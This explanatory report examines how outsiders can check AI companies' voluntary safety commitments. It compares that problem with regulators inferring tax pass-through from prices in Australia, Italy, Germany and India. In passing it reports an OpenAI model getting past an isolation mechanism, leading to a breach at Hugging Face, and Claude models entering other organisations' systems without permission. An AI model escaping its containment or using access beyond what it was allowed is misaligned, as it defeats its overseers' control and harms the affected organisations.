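# Checking whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments from evidence outside the companies

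## What have AI companies promised, and why is their own word weak evidence?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, hold back models whose risks they cannot control, mark the images and audio their systems generate, and follow safety rules they write themselves. These promises about safety are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required the companies to make them.

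Most of what the public knows about whether companies keep these promises comes from the companies themselves. Researchers, journalists and officials who want to check must rely on what they can observe from outside, such as released models, published documents, dates and incidents. How much they can verify depends first on what a company promised, and the wording has varied considerably between rounds of commitments.

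### The promises from 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the text explicitly targeted frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models of the day. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, among them Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied all sixteen signatories. The eight commitments, in brief, are these:

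1. Test models by red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to bring out dangerous behaviour, including help with weapons and cyberattacks.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous abilities and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and disloyal staff.
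4. Encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for instance by paying bounties.
5. Develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-generated audio and images.
6. Report publicly on what models can and cannot do, on suitable and unsuitable uses, and on safety tests.
7. Put research on societal risks first, including bias and privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, and support the education of students, workers and citizens.

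The commitments cover less than the list suggests. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The text gives no measure of overall power. On one reading, a company whose new model was slightly weaker than its best rival's had not committed to red-teaming it. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closes that gap by using the signing company's own most advanced model as the point of comparison. In both texts, the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

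Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did, and that only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. The wording was also too loose to check directly, so the researchers had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score the companies. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, noted that the testing promise did not specify what the tests would look like or who would run them, and that the companies would have tested their models anyway. If so, a company could keep the promise without changing anything, and an outsider looking for a change in testing around the date of signing would find none.

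The next round of commitments came out of the AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a catalogue record of the text, dates it to 21 May 2024 and attributes the announcement to the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. They promised to define thresholds of risk in advance and to keep their models below them. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, as saying that in the extreme case the companies would "not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". This promise is much more demanding than anything in the 2023 list, because keeping it could mean giving up a product.

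At Seoul, the companies also promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. According to the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to assign internal roles and resources for this work and to be "appropriately transparent to external actors". That last promise depends heavily on the word "appropriately", which the companies interpret for themselves. Rama (2024) pointed out in *Tech Giants Agree to Put Limits on Gen AI Systems* that the pledges were not legally binding.

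The documents that companies wrote to meet the Seoul pledge are safety frameworks, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to publish in 2023. A safety framework sets out how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a set of if-then rules. A typical rule might be that if tests show a model could substantially help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will not release the model until it has put specified safeguards in place. The company describes a model's tests, their results and the safeguards in a system card (also called a model card), which it publishes with the model.

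The company makes every judgement in such a rule, including what counts as substantial help, whether its tests were thorough enough to find it, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If it concludes that the model falls short of the threshold, the second half of the rule does not apply, and the public sees an ordinary product launch. The company can also rewrite the rule, as Anthropic did with parts of its framework in 2026, although some laws now make such frameworks binding to some extent.

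The latest major promise goes by two names. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published what Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call by its public title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. The signed document is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Six companies signed it alongside Trump: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Chief executives signed for five of them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the sixth. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four steps at length:

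1. The company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
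4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

Companies face no penalty for falling short of their commitments. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* as expecting the companies to be "policing each other". A rival has a motive to expose a breach, but it can see little more of another company's internal controls than the public can.

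As written, the accord is still an advance, since it is the first of these joint pledges to make an outside audit of a company's controls one of its main steps. But the company hires the auditor, the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four steps calls for publication. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the signatories have since agreed on. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and outsiders may never learn what they found, even if the auditors' names are known in January.

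It is also hard to tell what the White House accord changed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already put several of the practices into effect. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, likewise found that some of the steps repeated existing practice or earlier promises. Having a control in place also doesn't show that it works. Deutscher gives the example of an OpenAI model that got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, in the episode that led to a breach at the AI company Hugging Face.

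AI companies are still making pledges of this kind. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that the Ditchley Foundation drafted after King Charles III invited the industry to talks in Scotland (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

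### Self-reports and external indicators

Evidence about whether a company kept one of these promises is either a self-report or an external indicator. A self-report is the company's own statement about its conduct, in a system card, a blog post or an answer to a journalist. An external indicator is evidence that people outside the company can observe or measure, such as a released model's answers to a researcher's questions, or the presence or absence of a watermark in a picture.

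A document published by a company can be a self-report or external evidence, depending on which fact it is used to prove. Suppose a company promises a system card with every new model, then publishes one three weeks after the model's release. If the card states that testers found no dangerous skill at hacking, the reader has only the company's word for that. But the card's existence, date and exact wording are external facts that anyone can check, and the date alone shows that the company was late. Similarly, a reader can compare two versions of a safety framework and establish that a rule has disappeared without having to trust the company.

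Wang and colleagues scored companies only on material the companies had deliberately released, leaving out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A point on their scale means that the researchers found company documents sufficient to show that the company had taken the action being scored. They did not test for themselves whether it had.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

A company would probably publish a reassuring self-report whether or not it had kept its promise, so the report is weak evidence that it did. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of seeing the report if the company broke its promise, divided by the probability of seeing it if the company kept it. As a made-up example, suppose that 95 of every 100 companies that kept a testing promise would publish a reassuring system card, and that 80 of every 100 that broke it would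 do the same. The ratio is then 80/95, or about 0.84, and a reader who put the chance of a breach at 20% before reading the card should lower it to about 17%.

There are good reasons to think the second figure is high. The company chooses the test, and an easy test can miss an ability that a harder one would find. The company also grades the result, often against a threshold vague enough to leave room for argument. It gains from a pass, which lets it release the model and earn money from it, while a fail brings delay or expensive safeguards. Haste can also make the result unreliable without anyone lying. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster testing of models and that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

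Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on Anthropic's safety framework, has said that these incentives put companies under pressure to declare that their systems lack dangerous capabilities. He also said that Anthropic had made no unreasonable calls. The first statement deserves more weight because it runs against his employer's interest, whereas the second is an ordinary self-report that outsiders cannot confirm. Both can still be true, because a company could make a dozen borderline judgements, each of them reasonable and each in favour of release, without its framework ever preventing a release.

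A company's admission of failure can be strong evidence, because a company is unlikely to invent one. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord's wording on hacking to Anthropic's report of four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and to incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed. There is little reason to doubt that these incidents happened, but outsiders cannot tell from the admissions how many others the companies missed or kept to themselves.

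Companies may have good reasons to disclose less than their critics want. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and Wang and colleagues accept that security may explain some of the silence. They add that a company may lack the authority to publish what it has shared with a government or another company. On the promise to protect model weights, the sixteen companies scored 17% on average, and eleven scored zero. A zero may mean that a company has poor security, or that it has good security but doesn't disclose it. The promise also hardly applied to some signatories that largely do not build models. Still, the researchers think most companies could probably disclose more without harming their security, finances or reputation, and it is hard to see why a company could not at least confirm that it has a programme against insider threats.

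Outsiders can also misread technical evidence. After the signing, Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for anyone to come and get into such complex models. For example, a researcher who gets a model to answer questions about dangerous viruses has shown that it can answer them, but not that it adds to the danger. That depends on what a search engine would have given the same person. The company may have run that comparison, and the researcher may not have. This is a reason for outsiders to be careful about what they infer, but it doesn't make the company's own summary more trustworthy, because readers of the summary can't see the comparison either.

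AI companies often promise to do things that outsiders can't see but that should change something they can see, such as a model's behaviour or the date of a release. Governments have faced a similar problem with sales tax cuts. They usually want shoppers to get the benefit, and some have legally required sellers to lower their prices accordingly. No official can watch a seller decide what to do with the saving, and a seller who keeps it has every reason to deny doing so. But the decision should affect the price, which anyone can check. Tax and competition authorities have spent years working out how much a price can prove about that hidden decision, and they have made expensive mistakes along the way.

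## How do regulators tell from prices whether a tax cut was passed on?

Pass-through is the share of a change in tax or cost that is reflected in the price customers pay. If a government cuts the tax on a product by 10 cents and this lowers the price by 7 cents, pass-through is 70%. It is hard to establish how much a tax cut lowered a price, because the price can fall for unrelated reasons or stay the same when a rise in costs cancels out the tax cut.

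A fairly easy case shows the procedure. On 1 January 2019 Australia removed its 10% goods and services tax (GST) from menstrual products, and the Treasurer directed the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national competition and consumer regulator, to monitor the prices. The method in the ACCC's *Price monitoring of menstrual products following GST changes* (2019) comes down to four steps:

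1. Fix the saving per unit. A price that includes a 10% tax has eleven parts, one of which is tax, so removing the tax should lower the shelf price by about 9.1%. A $5 packet should then cost about $4.55.
2. Record prices before the change. ACCC staff collected prices on 27 December 2018, and the regulator later compelled 16 businesses to supply their own figures for that date.
3. Estimate the counterfactual, which here means the price customers would have paid had the tax stayed. The ACCC simply used the December price. That is reasonable over 18 days for a product whose costs barely move.
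4. Compare. Staff collected prices again on 14 January, and the ACCC asked retailers to explain any fall that differed from 9.1%.

As a formula:

pass-through = (counterfactual price − observed price) / saving per unit

The vast majority of the businesses cut their prices by the expected amount. Of the rest, one chain of petrol stations rounded its prices to end in zero, some shops had already marked products down for clearance, and a few had software errors. An online pharmacy group raised the price of a handful of items, saying it had reassessed its pricing, including on products it was selling below cost. A price list can't always show whether a retailer followed a rounding rule, had a software error or kept the money, but the ACCC could tell because it had the legal power to demand reasons.

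### How much of a tax cut should reach customers?

The ACCC expected the whole saving to reach the shelf. Economic theory often predicts less, even when every seller behaves normally.

Take a market with many competing sellers, none of which can set the price alone. Let p be the price buyers pay and t the tax per unit, so that sellers keep p − t. Buyers want the quantity D(p), sellers offer the quantity S(p − t), and the market settles where the two are equal:

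D(p) = S(p − t)

Now change the tax by a small amount dt. The price changes by some amount dp, and the two quantities must still match. Writing D′ and S′ for the slopes of demand and supply, this means

D′ × dp = S′ × (dp − dt), and therefore dp/dt = S′ / (S′ − D′)

D′ is negative, because people buy less at higher prices. Economists usually express the result in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. With both elasticities written as positive numbers, and a tax that is small relative to the price, the result becomes

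pass-through = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity)

A tax cut lowers the price, so people buy more. If sellers can supply the extra quantity at little extra cost, the price stays down and buyers get nearly the whole cut. If they can't, perhaps because refineries are already running at capacity, the extra demand pushes the price part of the way back up. Sellers then keep some of the tax cut, even though none of them decided to withhold it. *Welfare Effects of the 2026 Italian Fuel-Excise Cut* (Forte, 2026) uses a short-run demand elasticity of 0.30 for motor fuel. With that figure and an invented supply elasticity of 3, pass-through is 91%. With a supply elasticity of 0.3, it is 50%.

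A monopolist may also pass on only half. Suppose it faces the straight-line demand curve p = a − bQ, where Q is the quantity sold, and that each unit costs a constant amount c to make, plus the tax t. Its profit is (a − bQ − c − t) × Q. Profit is highest where a − 2bQ − c − t = 0, and putting that quantity back into the demand curve gives

p = (a + c + t) / 2

Each cent of tax therefore moves the price by half a cent. If a is 100, c is 20 and t is 20, the price is 70, and abolishing the tax lowers it to 60. The monopolist could cut the price further and sell more, but the extra sales would not make up for earning less on every unit it was already selling.

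The figure of one half depends on the demand curve being a straight line. *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review by the consultancy RBB Economics for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, explains that pass-through depends on how the demand curve bends, and that with some curves it exceeds 100%. In many models, more competition brings higher pass-through of a cost change that affects the whole industry, but the review finds that a wide range of rates is possible under both monopoly and perfect competition. A regulator therefore can't infer from a rate of 60% whether a seller is honest, or even how strong competition is.

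The overall rate can also lead people to blame the wrong company. Fuel passes from refiner to wholesaler to service station, and the overall rate is the product of the rates at each stage. If the refiner passes on 70% of a tax cut and the wholesaler and station pass on everything they receive, drivers get 70% of the cut and complain to the station, even though the refiner kept the rest.

Partial pass-through may therefore reflect ordinary economics rather than bad faith. But under a pass-through obligation, which is a legal duty to lower prices by the amount of the saving, the monopolist in the example breaks the law by setting its most profitable price.

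### Estimating the price without the tax cut

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the tax cut. Regulators and economists have three main ways to estimate those prices, and each relies on an assumption that can be wrong.

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the price would have stayed the same without the tax cut. This worked for tampons over 18 days, but it failed for cooking oil in Malawi, where the government removed value added tax (VAT) in April 2022 and inspectors then collected shop prices for a month. According to the International Competition Network's *ICN Toolkit for Price Monitoring* (2026), suppliers complied, but prices stayed high because economic conditions at home and abroad were pushing them up. Someone comparing only the prices before and after the cut would have wrongly concluded that suppliers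 hadn't passed it on.

A comparison with an unaffected group is meant to remove such outside pressures. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the price change in a place without the tax cut from the price change in the place with it. In an invented example, if fuel falls by 10 cents in Germany while it rises by 5 cents in France, the estimated effect of a German tax cut is a 15-cent reduction. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tax cut, German prices would have moved as French prices did. The ifo Institute's *Oil Companies Passing On 85 to 100 Percent of Fuel Discount* (2022) states this assumption for Germany's fuel tax cut of June 2022. On that assumption, the institute found that filling stations passed on all of the 17-cent cut on diesel and about 85% of the 35-cent cut on petrol.

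The comparison group's prices must also not respond to the tax cut. On 19 March 2026 Italy cut its fuel excise, a fixed tax per litre, by 20 cents. With 22% VAT on top, full pass-through would have lowered pump prices by 24.4 cents. Forte compared daily prices at Italian and French stations near the border. Among stations within 25 kilometres of the border, the estimated effect on petrol was only 17.9 cents, probably because French stations there cut their own prices to keep customers from driving to Italy. Those cuts narrowed the price difference that the method measures. At 50 to 75 kilometres, where French prices no longer responded, the estimate was 20.3 cents for petrol and 18.2 for diesel, or 83% and 74% of the full amount. Those percentages are uncertain by a few points because Italian prices had already drifted down against French ones before the cut, by about one cent for petrol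 and two for diesel. The same decree also banned price increases within the day and introduced monitoring of margins, and Forte cannot separate the effects of those rules from the effect of the tax cut.

Researchers can get quite different estimates for the same tax cut. *Heterogeneous Pass-through over Space and Time*, by Frondel, Thiel and Vance, again used France as the comparison and estimated that average pass-through of the 2022 German cut was 87% for diesel and 71% for petrol over the three months it lasted. The published version, *The distributional consequences of tax pass-through*, gives 96% and 82%. When Gregor and Haucap (2025), in *The Rise of Refinery Margins*, gave more weight to prices at times when drivers bought more fuel, their estimates dropped to about 58% for diesel and 70% for petrol. Their weighting seems better for measuring how much money drivers saved, and the lower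 estimates suggest that refineries kept more of the cut when demand was high. But estimates for diesel still run from 58% to 100%, so a company accused of keeping the money could cite a respectable study in its defence.

Interested parties can use the method too. UNITI (2026), a trade association of German fuel sellers, compared Germany with France during another temporary tax cut in May and June 2026. It estimated that prices fell by 17.26 cents for diesel and 19.77 cents for petrol, against a tax cut of 16.7 cents, and used the result to argue against a planned change to competition law. *Tankrabatt* (2026) reports a more cautious finding by ifo, that oil companies were passing on a large part of the cut. UNITI's petrol figure is 118% of the tax cut, which is possible in theory, but an error of a few cents in the estimate of what prices would have been without the cut explains it at least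 as well. UNITI's claim is still better evidence than an unsupported assurance, because anyone with the two countries' prices can repeat the calculation.

A third method is to monitor margins. The regulator subtracts a measure of the seller's costs from the retail price and checks whether the difference grows when the tax falls. The ACCC tracks what it calls gross indicative retail differences, which are retail fuel prices minus indicative wholesale prices. Comparing prices this way assumes that the wholesale figure tracks what sellers actually pay and that the margin would otherwise have stayed at its usual level. The German research institute ZEW, working with the Düsseldorf institute DICE, found that petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre after a package of fuel measures took effect in Germany on 1 April 2026. ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* (2026) leaves the effect on diesel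 open because international diesel prices had been too volatile. Retail margins also don't show how much money a refiner keeps, because that money is already part of the wholesale price.

### Australia's fuel excise cut of 2026

These methods were applied to Australia's fuel excise cut when the market was very unstable. Fuel prices surged after war between the United States, Israel and Iran escalated on 28 February 2026. On 30 March the government announced that it would halve the excise from 52.6 to 26.3 cents a litre on 1 April. A deal with the states then took off roughly another 5.7 cents, for a total of 32. The ACCC (2026) told fuel companies that it expected pump prices to fall by about 26.3 cents at first and ultimately by 32, compared with what they would have been without the cut. That baseline matters a great deal, as some invented figures show.

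Suppose that pump prices fall by 12 cents after the first cut, while wholesale costs before tax rise by 10 cents. The naive calculation compares the fall with the tax cut:

12 / 26.3 = 46%

But without the tax cut, the pump price would presumably have risen by 10 cents. Against that counterfactual it has fallen by 22:

(12 + 10) / 26.3 = 84%

The same prices could be used to argue that sellers profiteered or that they passed on most of the tax cut. The adjusted figure of 84% depends on the assumption that sellers would have passed on the whole 10-cent rise in costs. If they would have passed on only half of it, the rate is 65%. Australia also charges GST on the excise, so a cut of 26.3 cents should lower the pump price by 28.9 cents, which reduces the 84% to 76%.

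Stations can also have a fair reason to delay passing on a cut. Australia collects the excise when fuel leaves the terminal, as CarExpert's *The fuel excise has been cut* (2026) explains, so on 1 April most stations were still selling fuel taxed at the old rate. In remote areas with low sales, that stock could last a week or two. But the ACCC had noticed that many stations raised their prices when the war began without waiting for new stock. Some had switched to pricing by what it would cost to refill their tanks. A station that raised prices on that basis has a poor case for waiting to sell its old stock before lowering them.

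On the first day of the cut, average prices in the five largest cities fell by 16.7 cents for petrol and 15.0 cents for diesel. Petrol fell by 25.4 cents in Darwin but only 7.2 in Perth. Within weeks, ACAPMAG's *Energy analysts raise concerns on fuel excise cut* (2026) reported that diesel had climbed back almost to its price before the cut, at more than $3.20 a litre, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no pass-through. The ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) of 26 June attributes this to international diesel prices, which rose around the time of the cut and largely offset it. The ACCC thinks diesel would probably have become significantly more expensive in early April without the cut.

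By 24 June pump prices had fallen sharply, but so had the international benchmark prices that largely determine them. The report's key messages give these changes but no pass-through rate. A rough rate is the amount the pump price fell relative to the benchmark, divided by 32 cents. The table shows this rate, calculated from the ACCC's figures for the five largest cities, measured from both the day before the tax cut and 20 February, about a week before the war escalated.

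| Fuel and starting date | Pump price, cents a litre | Benchmark, cents a litre | Fall beyond the benchmark | Share of the 32-cent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, from 31 March | −100.1 | about −32 | about 68 | about 213% |
| Petrol, from 20 February | −13.8 | about +26 | about 40 | about 124% |
| Diesel, from 31 March | −142.3 | about −107 | about 35 | about 110% |
| Diesel, from 20 February | +3.5 | about +23 | about 20 | about 61% |

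The 213% figure for petrol is too high to be a believable measure of how much of the tax cut sellers passed on. Petrol was probably unusually expensive relative to its cost on 31 March, so part of the later fall was a return to normal. The February date has problems too, because petrol prices in these cities normally move in cycles and a single day may fall at a high or a low. For diesel, the same report gives both 110% and 61%, so a retailer could cite the higher figure and a critic the lower.

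The starting date also matters because sellers can raise prices before they cut them. The ACCC had received reports that some retailers did this soon after the government announced the tax cut, and warned that it could be misleading conduct under consumer law. A baseline price from 31 March, the day after the announcement, would include any such increase and so overstate how much of the tax cut was passed on. A baseline from before the announcement would avoid this problem, but in this case it would also bring in a more volatile period.

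The government restored half of the 32 cents on 1 July. It restored the rest at the start of August, according to *After the fuel excise discount* (2026) by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute found it hard to tell whether the discount had eased inflation, because the underlying cost of fuel was falling at the same time.

### Australia's carbon tax repeal

In 2026 the ACCC could threaten fuel sellers over misleading statements about prices. Parliament had given it much stronger powers in 2014. Australia had put a price on greenhouse gas emissions in July 2012, and a new government promised that abolishing this carbon tax would cut household bills. Parliament passed the repeal on 17 July 2014 and backdated it to 1 July.

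The repeal came with a pass-through obligation, which ran until 30 June 2015. It covered natural gas, electricity, synthetic greenhouse gases (mostly refrigerants for fridges and air conditioners) and equipment containing those gases. The ACCC's *Report to the Minister under s 95ZE* (2014) defined "price exploitation" as setting a price that did not pass through all of a company's direct and indirect cost savings from the repeal. The obligation made no exception for companies that would ordinarily pass on less, such as a monopolist that would pass on half, although the law let the ACCC consider a company's other costs.

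K&L Gates' *Carbon Tax Repeal Places Spotlight on Price Reductions* (2014), a law firm's briefing for affected businesses, sets out how the ACCC could enforce the duty:

- Certain electricity and gas suppliers and bulk importers of synthetic gases faced a penalty of 250% of any savings they failed to pass on.
- Courts could also impose penalties of up to A$1,100,070 on a company and A$220,150 on an individual for price exploitation, and the same maximum applied to misleading claims about the effect of the repeal. Injunctions, damages and refunds were available too.
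- The ACCC could issue a notice to a company it suspected of price exploitation. The notice itself counted as prima facie evidence of the breach, which left it to the company to show that it had passed the savings on.
- An estimated 100 businesses had to answer compulsory notices that required them to explain and substantiate how the repeal affected their costs and prices.
- Those businesses also had 30 days to produce a substantiation statement, estimating the savings they would pass on to each class of customer. Energy suppliers had to tell their customers the estimate.

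Under the 250% penalty, a supplier that kept $1 million risked losing $2.5 million, so cheating was profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught was below 40%.

In March 2014, while the tax was still in force, the ACCC sent 351 voluntary information requests to suppliers and companies liable for the tax, and another 16 to businesses that had made public statements about its impact. It later sent a second round of 197. The replies showed that the saving was hard to calculate. Companies had trouble quantifying their carbon costs, some had received government assistance that offset the tax, and their prices contained many components unrelated to carbon. A retailer might also have absorbed part of the tax in 2012 instead of charging customers for it, but the duty, read literally, still required it to pass on its whole saving in 2014.

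When the monitoring ended, the ACCC (2015) said it was satisfied that all electricity and gas suppliers and all bulk importers of synthetic gases had passed on all their savings. It calculated that households saved between $153 and $269 directly on electricity and gas. It found no price exploitation, imposed no penalties and took no enforcement action under the price reduction law.

That zero could mean that everyone complied or that the ACCC failed to detect those who did not. There is good evidence for compliance. The ACCC had a limited number of companies to watch, knew their prices before the repeal, and had an estimate on record from each that customers could compare with their bills. The price of bulk synthetic gases, which the carbon levy had made much more expensive, fell from $38–$109 a kilogram to $8–$34. The ACCC would probably have noticed if a large electricity retailer had kept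 most of its saving.

Smaller shortfalls are harder to detect. Thomas reported in *Latest figures confirm carbon tax repeal not as effective as promised* that, by the ACCC's figures, the repeal cut electricity prices by an average of 7.3%. A retailer that kept a tenth of a saving that size would have left bills about 0.7% too high, a difference that changes in other costs could easily hide. The companies also made the initial estimates of their savings, so one that understated its saving and passed on all of the understated amount would have appeared compliant unless someone checked its costs.

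Thomas contrasts the 7.3% fall in electricity prices with the 9% the government had promised, and a 4.8% fall in gas prices with a promised 7%. The gaps are not necessarily money the companies kept, because the electricity promise, at least, came from Treasury modelling that may have been wrong.

The zero also covered less than the government's main claim, that the average household would save $550. The ACCC called that estimate reasonable, but the direct savings it had calculated itself made up at most about half of the $550. Most of the rest was supposed to reach households through cheaper food, transport, council rates and so on. The pass-through obligation did not extend to most of those goods, and the ACCC expected the savings to flow down the supply chain over time. The zero is strong evidence that energy suppliers did not withhold savings on a large scale, but it is weak evidence about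 small amounts and has almost no bearing on the rest of the economy.

### Prices rise more readily than they fall

A finding of perfect compliance also deserves a second look because prices can respond less to tax cuts than to tax increases. *What Goes Up May Not Come Down* (Benzarti, Carloni and colleagues, 2020) studied hairdressers in Finland, where the government cut VAT by 14 percentage points in 2007 and raised it by 14 points in 2012. Prices responded about twice as much to the increase as to the cut. The paper found a similar asymmetry across all VAT changes in the European Union between 1996 and 2015, and it persisted for several years. RBB Economics had reviewed earlier studies of cost changes in general and concluded that such asymmetries exist in the short run but fade. The newer and more direct evidence on VAT suggests that they may not fade with time.

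Competition seems to increase how much of a tax cut is passed on. *Spatial Competition and Pass-through of Fuel Taxes* (von Waldow and Link, 2026) found that competitive pressure made German fuel stations respond more to the 2022 tax cut, but that the pattern reversed when the cut ended. After Australia restored 16 cents of fuel excise on 1 July 2026, the ACCC found that diesel had risen by more than 17.6 cents (the 16 cents plus GST) in about 94% of the regional locations it monitors. Other costs may have contributed to the rise, so it is not a clean measure of pass-through.

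Because of this asymmetry, a regulator can't reliably use a past tax increase to predict how much of a tax cut sellers will pass on. Sellers who passed on all of an increase but only half of a cut would fit the European pattern, and this need not involve unusual misconduct. The asymmetry also makes the full pass-through of 2014 more impressive, if it was real. Heavy penalties and close supervision could explain why energy suppliers passed on more of their tax cut than Finnish hairdressers, who faced neither.

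### Four conditions for inference from prices

Where regulators and economists have managed to infer pass-through from prices, they have relied on four conditions:

1. **A known saving.** Someone must be able to say in cents or per cent what full pass-through would look like. The GST removal gave 9.1% by arithmetic. The carbon tax repeal required an estimate for each company, and disputes over how to calculate the saving later did serious damage to India's anti-profiteering cases.
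2. **A dated change.** A sharp date separates the effect of the tax from slower trends. The date that counts is the one on which the seller's costs change, which for fuel can come days or weeks after the law takes effect, and the baseline should come from before sellers knew about the cut.
3. **Frequent prices.** Forte could see Italian petrol reach its new level two days after the cut because every station in the country must report its prices and the ministry publishes them daily. With quarterly averages, the tax cut and the oil shock that prompted it would have blurred into one movement.
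4. **A comparison.** This may be a neighbouring country, an unaffected product or a reliable measure of cost, so long as it shows what would have happened anyway.

The carbon tax repeal met the fourth condition poorly, because it took effect across all of Australia at once and left no untaxed neighbour to compare with. The ACCC made up for this by requiring companies to hand over and justify their cost figures, which nobody could have worked out from prices alone.

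## Why did India's enforcement of tax cuts break down?

In 2017 India required nearly every business in the country to pass tax cuts on to customers, and in 2025 it stopped accepting complaints about violations. The National Anti-Profiteering Authority, which enforced the rule for most of that time, never published a formula for calculating how much a seller owed. More than a hundred companies challenged the system in court.

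*Anti-profiteering Provisions under Indian GST* (Butani, Agrawal and Wadhara, 2024) traces the government's desire for such a law to the introduction of VAT in 2005, when officials saw many businesses keep the benefit of lower tax rates and had no legal means of stopping them. India's national auditor later examined a small sample of prices and found that manufacturers had not lowered their maximum retail prices even where tax rates had fallen substantially.

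On 1 July 2017 India replaced many national and state taxes with a single GST. Section 171 of the new act required sellers to pass on any cut in the tax rate and any new input tax credit through a "commensurate reduction in prices", but the act did not define "commensurate". An input tax credit is tax that a business has paid on its purchases and may subtract from the tax it owes on its sales.

The government set up the Authority on 28 November 2017, two weeks after a large round of rate cuts took effect. It had a chairman and four members drawn from the tax service, and the GST Council, the body of finance ministers that sets the tax, planned for it to last two years. The Authority could order a seller to lower its prices and refund customers with 18% interest, and it could cancel the seller's tax registration. If nobody could identify the customers, the refund money went to public consumer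 welfare funds. A seller who disagreed had no right of appeal and had to petition a High Court.

The rules let the National Anti-Profiteering Authority choose how to calculate profiteering. It issued its *Methodology and Procedure, 2018* (2018) in March 2018, but none of the document's 41 paragraphs explains the calculation. They cover matters such as the Authority's official seal, its office hours, the conduct of hearings and the price of photocopies. The GST Council (2024) answered "What is the methodology" in its published FAQ by citing the rule that gave the Authority the power to decide.

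### The Vaseline case

The calculation can be simple, as in one of the Authority's early cases. Sharma Trading Company distributed 400 ml bottles of Vaseline for Hindustan Unilever, India's largest consumer goods company. On 15 November 2017, the GST on these bottles fell from 28% to 18%. A customer who had bought ten in September bought 20 more that day and found that the price had not changed. The table uses the invoices described in the Delhi High Court's *Sharma Trading Company versus Union of India & Ors* (2025).

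| | Base price, rupees | GST, rupees | Customer pays, rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut, at 28% | 166.90 | 46.73 | 213.63 |
| After the cut, as charged at 18% | 181.05 | 32.59 | about 213.63 |
| After the cut, at the old base price | 166.90 | 30.04 | 196.94 |

The base price rose by 14.15 rupees, almost exactly as much as the tax fell, so none of the tax cut reached the customer. At the old base price, the customer would have paid 16.69 rupees (7.8%) less. In September 2018 the Authority ordered the distributor to give up about 550,000 rupees for its sales up to the end of January.

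The invoices show that customers did not get the tax cut, but not who kept it. Sharma Trading, the distributor, said that Hindustan Unilever had changed the base price in the billing software and that it had to charge what the software showed. Other figures in the order support this. The distributor's purchase price before tax appears to have risen from 158.66 to 172.77 rupees, which would have left its margin almost unchanged at a little over 8 rupees a bottle. The Authority still held the distributor responsible, because as a registered dealer it knew that the tax had fallen and it had produced no evidence of objecting to the new price. But the Authority allowed that Hindustan Unilever might already have paid the money over, in which case the distributor would owe only interest.

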